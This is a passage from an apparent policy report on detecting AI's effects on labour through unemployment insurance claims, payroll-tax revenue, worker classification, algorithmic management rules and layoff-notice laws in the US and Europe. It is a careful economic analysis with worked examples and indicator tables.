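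These rules exclude new graduates and most self-employed people. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed people at about 16.5 million in 2025. The rules also work against people with low or irregular pay. According to the Peterson Foundation, only a quarter of low-wage workers received benefits during the 2007–2009 recession, and workers above the 30th percentile of wages were twice as likely to receive them. If a firm responds to AI by replacing an employee with a freelancer, one fewer worker is covered.

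The time limit on unemployment benefits is based on the assumption that most claimants will find another job within about six months. In the year to July 2026, people in the US drew benefits for 15.9 weeks on average, and about 36 percent used up their entitlement (US Department of Labor, 2026). Some of those who used it up live in states with short limits, so the 36 percent figure does not by itself mean that work has become harder to find. A steady rise in that share while the limits stayed the same would be more worrying.

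### The falling recipiency rate

The recipiency rate is the number of people drawing regular state benefits divided by the number of unemployed people in the household survey. It was around 50 percent in the 1950s and 40 percent in the 1960s and 1970s, then fell to 30 percent in 1984, according to the US Department of Labor's *Regular Program Insured Unemployment as a Percent of Total Unemployment*. The department attributes part of the fall to states that tightened their requirements when their funds ran low. The rate recovered in the 1990s and then fell again. According to NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience*, it was 27 percent in 2024, ranging from under 9 percent in Kentucky to nearly 59 percent in Minnesota. Both states have access to the same AI, so a low rate depends a lot on how a state designs and runs its programme.

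Cramer and Nunn tried to separate the effect of changing rules from that of a changing workforce. Using the household survey, they estimated the share of unemployed people who had a qualifying reason for being out of work and had not yet passed their state's time limit. By this measure, eligibility fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, to 46.1 percent. They then recalculated the 2024 figure using states' 2000 time limits, and again using the 2000 mix of layoffs and spell lengths among the unemployed. Shorter limits accounted for 2.6 points of the fall, and changes among the unemployed, mainly longer spells out of work, accounted for 2.1 points.

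This is a good model for monitoring because it estimates what would have happened under fixed rules. But the household survey has little data on past earnings, so Cramer and Nunn had to leave out the earnings test. Their estimate would therefore miss a rise in the number of laid-off people who had worked too little to qualify, which is one of the main changes to look for when monitoring the effects of AI.

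Actual receipt fell by more than 9 points over the same period, almost twice as much as estimated eligibility, so something other than eligibility must also have changed, such as how hard it is to apply. In a 2022 survey of people who had not applied, excluding those who thought they were ineligible, 25 percent expected to return to work soon, 20 percent disliked the programme or saw no need for it, and 9 percent did not know about it or how to file.

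Job losses in 2025 were a small test of the unemployment benefit system. NELP (2026) found that Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over the year, but the number of people on benefits there fell by 12.8 percent. In Oregon, where unemployment also rose by 0.9 points, the number of people on benefits rose by 17.9 percent. Nationally, the number of unemployed people grew from 6.87 million in January 2025 to 7.57 million in February 2026, while the number on state benefits stayed at about 1.85 million, so the ratio of people on benefits to unemployed people fell from about 27 percent to about 24 percent.

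The recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who draw benefits, can fall for several reasons. Suppose 27 of every 100 unemployed people draw benefits, and 10 graduates who don't qualify for them become unemployed. The rate drops to 27 out of 110, or 24.5 percent, although nobody has lost a benefit. A state could cause the same drop by shortening the time limit on benefits. To tell the two causes apart, an observer would need to know how many of the unemployed are new to the labor market and whether the state had changed its rules.

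### Benefits that shrink against wages

Even people who qualify may get a benefit that covers much less of their wage than it once would have. In *Back to the base-ics*, a study for the Niskanen Center think tank, Raderman (2026) compared states that automatically raise the amount of wages they tax with states that leave increases to their legislatures. In the first group, the average benefit was about 40 percent of the average wage in both 2000 and 2023. In the second, it fell from 34 to 30 percent. In California it fell from 31 percent around 2000 to 22 percent in 2023, largely because the state had not raised its maximum benefit since 2004.

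California still pays unemployed claimants up to half of their former weekly earnings, to a maximum of $450 a week. A receptionist who earned $800 a week gets $400. A software developer who earned $150,000 a year, or about $2,885 a week, gets $450, less than 16 percent of former earnings. Raising the maximum would fix this, so it is policy drift rather than obsolescence. If AI begins to displace well-paid office workers, the frozen maximum will affect many more people.

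An indicator of wage replacement also needs a fixed definition. The US Department of Labor's *UI Replacement Rates Report* compares benefits with claimants' former wages, whereas Raderman's ratio compares them with the average wage of all covered workers. Claimants tend to earn less than average, so the first measure gives higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) reports that the replacement rate between 1996 and 2016 averaged 42.6 percent of former earnings in Louisiana, the lowest of any state, and 67.1 percent in Hawaii. A layoff of highly paid staff would lower the department's measure even if no state changed its benefits.

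### California's tracker

In June 2026 California became the first state to sort its unemployment claims by AI exposure. The California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, built the tracker with the state's employment department. Applicants pick their former occupation from a list, and the researchers match it to two exposure scores. One is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time the occupation's tasks take, and the other on actual use of Claude. Claimants in the top quarter of scores count as highly exposed.

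*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in such job loss through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the researchers do not consider the rise statistically significant.

They did find that claims increased in some groups. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high.

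The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the first increase. Claims from these graduates peaked eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had worked out how to use it. They then fell, reversing about two-thirds of the rise, while AI systems became far more capable. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants had begun to climb months before the release. Hyman and colleagues also think the 2023 peak probably reflects the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They find it harder to explain why claims have stayed above their old level for so long, and regard this as a possible early sign of AI's effects.

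The tracker was tested on six large employers that had publicly announced cuts because of AI. Claims from these firms ran at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the planned layoffs, mostly among highly exposed workers. About 58 percent of the affected staff filed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a large, sudden layoff, but the test relied on the employers' word that AI was the reason. Since 2025, New York has asked employers whether AI is a reason for the cuts, on the form they must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed it in the first year and none named AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow*. A company may have reasons to mention AI to investors and leave it off a government form, so neither kind of statement is good evidence of the cause.

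The monthly updates since June have been uneventful. In October 2026 the three-month average of highly exposed claims was about 49,800, down 1.3 percent from September, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). Combining the updates into one series requires care, because the September update describes a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims, while the averages printed beneath it are unadjusted and fell by 4.4 percent.

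The updates also show that the average rose by about 500 claims in July, an increase the researchers considered normal. If 58 percent of laid-off workers file, 500 claims correspond to about 860 layoffs. AI could therefore put that many insured Californians out of work every month without the increase looking unusual.

### People whom claims cannot count

Benefit claims cannot show reduced hiring, which the payroll studies found to be the main harm to young workers. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase in claims from young people in exposed occupations. This did not surprise them, because young workers are less likely to know about the benefit or qualify for it. The tracker's public chart leaves out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few to give a steady line, but the downloadable data includes them.

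Unemployment claims can give a misleading picture of the job market. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Initial Unemployment Claims Plummeted in the Week of July 18* (2026) reports that Americans filed only 187,000 new claims in the week ending July 18, 2026, the fewest since September 1969, when the labour force was about half its present size. Claims alone would suggest the healthiest job market in more than half a century, but young people were struggling to get into office work at the time. This can happen if firms keep their existing staff and recruit very few new people.

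Unemployment claims also leave out the self-employed, people who find work quickly, and people who give up looking. A freelance designer who loses clients to an image generator may lose most of their income without appearing in any unemployment record. Income tax returns would show the loss, but usually more than a year later.

### Repair the insurance or build something else

In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist argues for repairing unemployment insurance. Nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so a programme designed for a particular group may help the wrong people. Ten years ago, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but demand for them has since grown, so special subsidies for them would have been a waste. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, and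 officials can pay claims without deciding whether AI, a recession or a trade dispute caused the layoff. The economist concedes that the system struggled badly during the pandemic.

Equitable Growth agrees that states should make unemployment insurance easier to get and more generous, but doubts that this would be enough if AI changed the structure of the economy. The insurance gives people time to look for a job but does not retrain them. If many people with similar skills lose their jobs at once, they will compete for the same vacancies and take longer to find work. In the last two recessions before the pandemic, many recipients ran out of benefits before they found work, even after Congress extended the payments, and their households then cut spending sharply.

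The two positions differ mainly over what happens after a layoff. If most displaced people find other work within a year, as they have after earlier waves of automation, better insurance would cover most of the harm to people who lose jobs. Otherwise, longer benefits would only postpone the problem. The share of claimants who use up their benefits is direct evidence of which is happening. That share doesn't include the graduate, who needs a different rule in either case.

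Experience from 2020 suggests that governments can close the coverage gap quickly. Congress temporarily extended benefits to the self-employed, gig workers and people with little work history, and the recipiency rate rose to as much as 88 percent. The rate still varied widely by state, reaching 90 percent in California but only 25 percent in Florida. Excluding these groups is therefore technically reversible, but it took a national emergency to persuade Congress, and the old rules returned when the emergency ended.

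### How growth can shrink a benefit fund

A fund that lives on a payroll tax has an income of

revenue = tax rate × labour share × GDP.

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Suppose GDP is 100, workers receive 60 percent of it as wages, and wages are taxed at 15 percent. The fund then collects 9. The table shows what happens if AI helps GDP grow to 120.

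| Case | GDP | Labour share | Wages | Revenue at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60.0 | 9.00 |
| Labour share holds | 120 | 60% | 72.0 | 10.80 |
| Break-even | 120 | 50% | 60.0 | 9.00 |
| Labour share falls further | 120 | 48% | 57.6 | 8.64 |

In the last case, the economy has grown by a fifth but the fund's income has fallen by 4 percent. The government would have to raise the tax rate to 15.6 percent to collect 9 again, and to 18.75 percent for the fund's income to grow as much as the economy.

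The harm to the fund depends on why total wages fell. If the same number of people work for slightly less pay, benefits tied to wages also fall, and the fund may stay in balance. If fewer people work, the fund loses contributors and gains claimants. Total wages are the same in both cases, so a monitor should also record the number of insured jobs.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, modelled how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue fell too (ITIF, 2026). The break-even row above is the simplest version of that calculation. At 2 percent growth a year, GDP would be 22 percent larger after ten years, so the labour share could fall from 60 percent to about 49 percent before payroll revenue dropped below its starting level. ITIF considers a fall in revenue highly unlikely because it expects displaced workers to move into other jobs, and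 it advises governments not to redesign their taxes in anticipation.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, make the opposite assumption, that machines will be able to do virtually all economically valuable work. They argue that revenue from labour taxes would then fall first, and that governments should rely more on taxing consumption. Later, if AI systems used up a growing share of resources, human consumption might also become too small a tax base. They disagree with ITIF about whether people will keep finding paid work, but both sides could accept the arithmetic in the table.

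Korinek and Lockwood also derive a limit on what any tax on labour could raise, which the token-tax proposal below quotes:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the limit falls from 46 to 39 percent of GDP as the labour share falls from 60 to 48 percent. Even 39 percent is far more than payroll taxes collect anywhere, so governments would meet political resistance to higher rates long before they reached the limit. However, the limit approaches zero as the labour share does.

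### Measured labour shares

The American labour share has fallen, but mostly before modern AI. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, workers in the non-farm business sector received more than 60 percent of the value of output around 2000 and about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimates a much smaller worldwide decline, from about 54 percent in 2004 to just over 52 percent in 2024. In Germany, employees received a larger share of national income in the early 2020s than in 2007.

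Economists have blamed the American decline on causes including trade, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of very profitable firms. A further drop in 2027 would point to AI only if it came faster than the old trend or was concentrated in industries that use AI heavily. The measure also requires judging how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is profit, since nobody can observe the split.

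### What the unemployment tax actually falls on

For American unemployment insurance, the simple formula must also include the share of wages that is taxed, because states tax only part of each worker's pay. Federal law sets the minimum at the first $7,000 a year, a figure Congress last raised in 1983. California still uses that minimum. Twenty-two states have laws that automatically raise the figure with wages. Raderman found that the tax in those states covered just over half of all wages in both 2000 and 2023. In states where the legislature must raise the figure itself, the covered share fell from 29 to 21 percent.

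That is a relative loss of 30 percent, greater than the loss from the falling labour share in the worked example, and AI did not cause it. Higher tax rates did not make up for it. Over the past decade, states without automatic increases raised about three-fifths as much, relative to the size of their economies, as states with them. In the pandemic recession, 28 percent of states with automatic increases had to borrow from the federal government to pay benefits, compared with 36 percent of states that relied on their legislatures.

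A low limit on taxable wages also makes the fund's revenue depend more on the number of jobs than on their salaries. If AI cut a Californian programmer's pay from $200,000 to $100,000, the fund would lose nothing, because it taxes only the first $7,000 of each salary. It would lose the same amount if a firm decided not to hire a receptionist as if the firm decided not to hire a programmer. For a fund like California's, the number of insured jobs is therefore a better warning sign than the labour share.

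States also charge a higher tax rate to employers whose former staff often claim benefits. A firm's rate will usually go up if it lays off 50 people, but not if it replaces 50 beginners by not hiring them. Raderman adds that fear of a higher rate can make employers wary of applicants with short or patchy work histories. If so, the tax makes it slightly harder for graduates to build the work record they need to qualify for the insurance.

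The usual measure of a state unemployment fund's health is its reserve divided by the state's total yearly wages. The US Department of Labor compares this ratio with the cost of benefits in the worst past years. The comparison helps show whether a fund could survive a recession, but it is a poor way to detect the effects of AI. Since 2004, California has paid out an average of 0.87 percent of covered wages a year and collected 0.69 percent, and its fund already owes billions of dollars, so if its finances worsen, the first explanation to check is the tax rules.

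### Taxing tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the AI that replaces taxed labour. The tax would apply to tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. It would work like a sales tax, so at a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on every $1 of tokens it sold.

Since AI companies could under-report their sales, the companies that rent them computing power would check the reports. They would first try to verify the number of tokens without access to the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal records. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue.

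The main objection to the tax is that it could discourage useful innovation. Taxing what businesses use to produce other things can make the whole economy less productive, because firms avoid the taxed tool even when it would be the best one. For similar reasons, staff at the International Monetary Fund advised against special taxes on AI in 2024 and preferred to strengthen general taxes on income from capital. Irwin and colleagues respond by exempting business use and taxing only final consumption. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood similarly distinguish between final AI services and productive investment.

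The exemption answers the objection but weakens the case for the tax as a substitute for payroll revenue. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks with AI is using tokens to run its business, so it would pay no tax to make up for the clerks' lost contributions to the benefit fund. A person who chats with an AI at home would pay, even though no job may be at stake. Revenue would also fall with the price of tokens unless use grew just as fast. Companies that run AI on their own computers would be hard to audit, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Even without the tax, audited token counts by country might be worth having as data.

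### Germany and Denmark

Germany finances unemployment insurance much as the textbook formula assumes. Employers and employees each pay 1.3 percent of wages up to a ceiling. Someone who has paid in for at least 12 of the past 30 months can claim 60 percent of former net pay, or 67 percent with children. A new graduate usually cannot, but may get a means-tested minimum income. The government funds this from general taxation, and it does not depend on past wages.

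Denmark comes closer to covering the graduate directly. Workers there can choose to join an unemployment insurance fund for a monthly fee, and the state covers most of the remaining cost from general taxation. A member with enough past income can draw up to 90 percent of former earnings for two years, although a fairly low maximum means well-paid people get much less. Graduates do not need past earnings. Someone who joins a fund within two weeks of finishing a vocational or university course of at least 18 months can normally claim a lower rate after a month.

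The Danish rule also improves the data, because a jobless graduate who would not appear in American claims appears in Danish records as soon as the first payment arrives. Researchers can link that payment to the person's degree. They could check whether claims rise fastest among graduates in fields where Danish firms have adopted AI, which would extend the central bank's study of hiring to the people firms did not hire. They would have to account for Denmark's 2023 cut in graduates' entitlement from two years to one, which could by itself reduce the number of graduates on benefits.

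Financing benefits from general taxation gives only limited protection against a fall in labour's share of national income. According to the OECD, social contributions bring in nearly two-fifths of tax revenue in Germany, about a quarter in the United States and almost none in Denmark. But Denmark gets more than half of its revenue from personal income tax, most of which comes from people's pay. Although income tax also falls on pensions and investment income, all three countries depend heavily on wages.

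In the earlier example, suppose the government raises half of the 9 it needs from wages and half from consumption, and consumption grows in line with GDP. When GDP rises to 120 and the labour share falls to 48 percent, the wage half shrinks to 4.32 and the consumption half grows to 5.40. Total revenue rises by 8 percent to 9.72, instead of falling by 4 percent, but it still grows much more slowly than GDP. If most of the new income went to a few people who saved it, consumption would grow more slowly and the advantage would be smaller.

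Coakley (2026), in *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition*, expects AI to take over parts of jobs before it eliminates them, and argues that social protection designed for stable, long-term employment copes badly with this gradual change. A worker whose employer cuts the working week from 40 hours to 30 pays about a quarter less in contributions but may never claim a benefit. Payroll tax records would show the drop in contributions well before unemployment records did.

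### Candidate indicators

The most useful missing indicator is the share of jobseekers who would fail the earnings test. American states could calculate it by matching a sample of jobseekers to the wage records they already hold. As with the other indicators, researchers could attribute a change to AI only by comparing fields or employers that use AI to different degrees.

| Indicator | Timeliness | Coverage | Ability to identify AI as the cause |
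|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from highly exposed occupations | Good: monthly, about two weeks after the month ends | Poor: only insured people who lose a job and apply | Poor alone, fair if matched to employers' use of AI |
| Share of jobseekers who fail the earnings test | Fair: quarterly at best | Good: includes graduates, but misses people who have stopped looking | Poor alone, fair if compared across fields of study |
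| Recipiency rate, recalculated under fixed rules | Fair: the recalculation takes time | Fair: all the unemployed, but not the underemployed | Poor |
| Share of claimants who use up their benefits | Poor: three to six months or more after the layoff | Poor: insured claimants only | Fair if compared across occupations |
| Average benefit relative to the average wage | Fair: quarterly, but it moves slowly | Poor: only people who receive benefits | Poor |
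| Insured jobs and taxed wages relative to GDP, under fixed tax rules | Fair: quarterly | Good for employees, none for the self-employed | Poor alone, fair if compared across industries |

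## Legal and workplace records: signs that labour law no longer fits

Labour law protects people while they work, and AI could weaken that protection in three ways without anyone changing the law. Firms could give more work to people who are not legally their employees. They could let software decide whom to hire, what to pay and whom to dismiss, in ways that existing legal duties do not cover. They could also come to need their workers less, which would leave workers with the right to bargain but much less leverage. Statistical offices, courts, regulators and unions keep records on all three, but few link a change to AI.

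### Work outside employee status

The obvious indicator is the share of workers who are not employees. In the United States it has barely changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that independent contractors made up 7.4 percent of workers in 2005, 6.9 percent in 2017 and 7.4 percent in July 2023. These figures are useful as a baseline but poor for early warning, because the surveys are years apart and cover only a person's main job, so a salaried accountant who drives for Uber at weekends counts as an employee.

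People who find work through apps are the best-documented group in Europe. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million and cites a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors. But in 2021 the Commission counted 28 million platform workers and forecast 43 million for 2025, so the 43 million figure may be the old forecast rather than a new count.

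Misclassified workers lose the minimum wage, and the Commission estimates that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in revenue. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, where most platforms treat couriers as self-employed, they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

Platforms show how software can undermine employee status. Courts often decide whether someone is an employee by asking who controls the work. A delivery company once needed a dispatcher to give riders orders, which looked like employment. Now an app can assign each delivery, set its price and send less work to a slow rider, while the contract describes the rider as an independent business. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, this way of organising work has spread to cleaning, care and translation. Much of the software is older than ChatGPT, so platforms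 show what automated management can do to labour law but are not evidence of recent AI's effects.

Court rulings are firmer evidence of misclassification than surveys, but they come late. In 2020, five years after the delivery app Glovo was founded, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that its couriers were employees. Spanish authorities are still seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. The number of disputes is hard to interpret because it can rise either when misclassification spreads or when riders find a union to pay their lawyers.

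Legislators and voters can also deliberately change who counts as an employee. California's courts and legislature made it harder to classify workers as contractors in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the state's voters exempted app-based drivers, after the companies spent some $200 million on the campaign. Many drivers there lack employee status because of that vote, so their position is not a sign of drift.

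A worker can have employee status without having an employer who controls the job. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting in German food delivery, where a small intermediary may employ the rider while the platform's app directs the work. Official statistics would count that rider as an ordinary employee. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that this would help. A monitor should therefore count workers whose legal employer does not direct their work, as well as those who have no employer.

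### Decisions that pass to software

Automated management has also reached ordinary jobs. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a Commission survey from October 2026 in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized European firms used AI or algorithmic management. Thirty-six percent named performance monitoring among their uses. An earlier OECD survey of managers found some form of algorithmic management in about 79 percent of firms in four European countries. The OECD survey also counted simpler tools, so the lower Commission figure does not show a decline. Neither figure shows that the law has failed, since a firm can use scheduling software and still respect all its workers' rights.

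Aloisi and De Stefano find gaps between three European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation limits what firms do with personal data, but a system that complies can still set a warehouse worker an unreasonable target. The AI Act requires oversight and transparency for the employment systems it classifies as high-risk, but it does not cover tools outside its definition of AI. The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on automated decisions, but it applies only to platforms.

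Courts and regulators have nevertheless applied existing law to some automated decisions. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts when they missed work, even through illness or a strike. No manager had to single out the strikers, because the software penalised all absences alike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. American courts are letting discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies.

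A count of legal cases about workplace software would include both failures of labour law and successes in enforcing it. It would be more informative to record the share of complaints that courts or regulators reject because no legal duty covers what the software did. A rise in that share while the rules stayed the same would be fairly direct evidence of obsolescence, but nobody appears to publish this figure.

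Another possible measure is how often human reviewers reverse automated decisions. The campaign group Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The reversal rate can also rise because reviewers become more careful, and it omits people who never appeal.

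Surveys of working conditions can reveal harm that never reaches a court. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which algorithmic performance monitoring was associated with strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict. This may be because stressful workplaces are more likely to buy monitoring software. But in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers about new technology improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains, so some of the harm probably depends on how a firm introduces the system.

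### Bargaining power

The usual measure of collective bargaining is coverage, the share of workers whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement. Across OECD countries, coverage fell from 45 percent in 1985 to 32 percent in 2017, and most of this decline came before modern AI. In the United States, where bargaining law has barely changed since 1959, unions represented 11 percent of employees in 2024.

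Collective bargaining coverage would also respond slowly to AI. Some governments, including France's, extend agreements to whole industries, so almost every French worker is covered although few belong to a union. If AI made those workers easy to replace, coverage could stay the same while each new agreement gave them less.

Strikes are more relevant, but their number is hard to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 33 American work stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 2023, compared with hundreds a year in the 1950s. Workers may strike less because they expect to lose, or because employers give in beforehand. The bureau records how many workers were involved and how many days were lost, but not who won.

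The outcomes of individual disputes can show whether employers still need their workers. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. Their work was highly exposed to language models, yet the studios still needed them. A fair test would compare successive contracts for the same group as the technology improves. The UC Berkeley Labor Center keeps an inventory of technology clauses in American union contracts, which would make such comparisons easier.

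The most useful missing record is how much an employer can produce during a strike, which would help fill in the earlier bargaining model. Suppose a call centre answers 40 percent of its usual calls during a strike in 2022 and 80 percent during one in 2027, with the same number of staff on strike. The workers have lost leverage even if both strikes end in the same raise.

### Layoff notices as a detector

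American laws known as WARN acts require employers to give notice of mass layoffs. According to the National Law Review, employers filing New York's notice tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed the notice in the first year after the state began asking about AI, and none named AI.

Company announcements give a very different picture. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. The firm attributed 142,393 cuts, 21 percent of the total, to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

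The 2025 count, about 5 percent of announced cuts, is the fairer comparison with New York's first year of forms. If 5 percent of New York's 160 companies had cut jobs because of AI and said so, about eight would have ticked the box, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in a thousand. Challenger counts jobs rather than companies, so a few very large layoffs could explain part of the gap, but employers were probably less candid on the forms than in their announcements.

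Employers have several reasons to leave the box blank. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions the risk to a company's reputation. It also notes that firms may take years to reorganise around a technology, so a manager may not connect a layoff with software bought long before. An employment lawyer told Giella that the state had not made clear what counts or whether an answer is mandatory. A New York proposal described by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, would also have required employers that blame AI to give the affected workers access to training. That would help the workers but make a truthful answer more expensive for the employer.

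In announcements, companies can instead have an incentive to overstate AI's role in job cuts. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Critics call this "AI-washing". Challenger's figures also vary sharply from month to month, with three low months before a large rise in November 2026. Because AI is cited for none of the job cuts on one form and 21 percent in another setting, a government can't use these sources to determine how many jobs AI has eliminated.

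Even if employers reported honestly, New York's layoff notices would miss small firms, small cuts and reduced hiring. The law applies only to employers with at least 50 full-time employees that plan to lay off at least 25 people.

Several laws and bills would ask for more.

| Measure | Status | What employers would report | Would it show reduced hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI act | In effect since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | No |
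| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, in effect from July 2027 | Whether AI or automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Not from notices, but the state must also study hiring |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, still unsigned in late August | Jobs and hours lost or added because of AI, and posts left unfilled | Partly |
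| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 | AI-related layoffs and other effects on jobs | Possibly |

California will publish a quarterly summary of the displacement that employers report. But the law doesn't change the size thresholds or penalties for layoff notices, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so the summary will miss the same small layoffs that the notices already miss.

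New York's pending act would be the better detector. As described in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually, including on jobs they chose not to refill because of AI. It would still miss jobs that firms never create because of AI. If a firm's sales grow by a fifth and AI lets it manage with the same 200 people, it would have nothing to report, although it might otherwise have hired 40 more.

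All these measures rely on employers to judge the cause of dismissals. Officials could check those judgements by matching each notice to the occupations affected and to the firm's later vacancies. If a company says it dismissed its customer service staff because of AI but advertises the same jobs six months later, AI probably did not replace them.

### Whether Europe can update its rules in time

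The European Union has tried to fix two of these weaknesses, employee status and automated management. The Platform Work Directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems.

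| Step | Platform Work Directive | Quality Jobs Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission announces a law | By early 2021 | September 2025 |
| Commission publishes a proposal | December 2021 | Expected on 15 December 2026 |
| EU adopts it | October 2024 | Not yet |
| Deadline for national law | 2 December 2026 | None yet |

In October 2016, when Britain was still in the EU, a London tribunal ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to a minimum wage and holiday pay. The directive's deadline came ten years after that clear public sign of the problem. That is quick compared with the half-century American states took to replace their rules on workplace accidents.

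But Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only EU countries to meet the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

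Germany had not published a draft. It was also the only government to abstain when the others adopted the directive, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026), which argues that any national government can undo a shared decision by doing nothing. This resembles the drift Hacker described in Congress, except that here the new law has already passed. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

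The EU can fine member states that are late in adopting its rules, but the process takes years. In March 2025 its Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for failing to adopt rules on whistle-blowers that had been due in December 2021. At the same pace, fines for failing to adopt the rules on platform work would arrive in early 2030.

The Commission drafted the directive a year before the release of ChatGPT and limited it to platforms. By the directive's deadline, many ordinary employers were using tools similar to the platforms'. The Quality Jobs Act is meant to extend protection to their workers. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five priorities, along with safety, subcontracting, support for workers through digital and green change, and enforcement.

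The Act's contents are still uncertain. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, noted in July that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation objected that some of the options were not binding. The second consultation was planned for spring but opened only in July. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that a week before the text's expected publication, unions were asking the Commission to rework it. If the Act takes as long as the platform directive did from proposal to deadline, member states will have until December 2031 to put its rules into national law.

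Europe has therefore had more trouble with agreement and enforcement than with detection. But the directive should also improve detection. Platforms will have to declare work in the country where people do it (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026), so officials could count platform workers instead of relying on a forecast.

### Employer power or technology?

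Some economists think this attention to AI is misplaced. At a webinar in May 2026, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (2026) argued that technology mostly determines how fast an economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the gains. In their view, American workers had weak protection long before AI, and this weakness makes AI threatening to them. Their remedy would be better social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and low unemployment, whatever the next technology is.

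The history of American labour law supports much of this argument. Union membership fell for decades while employers blocked reform, and language models played no part in that. The argument also guards against the common monitoring mistake of blaming AI for any bad outcome in a workplace that uses it.

However, employers' power depends partly on technology. Software that watches every worker gives a manager more control than any supervisor could have, and Aloisi and De Stefano warn that it can deter union activity. If AI can also do the work during a strike, a union loses leverage even under an excellent law. Bivens and Zipperer partly agree, describing AI as one of the tools employers use to disempower workers. The remaining disagreement is over whether stronger bargaining rights would be enough to protect workers whom AI had made easy to replace.

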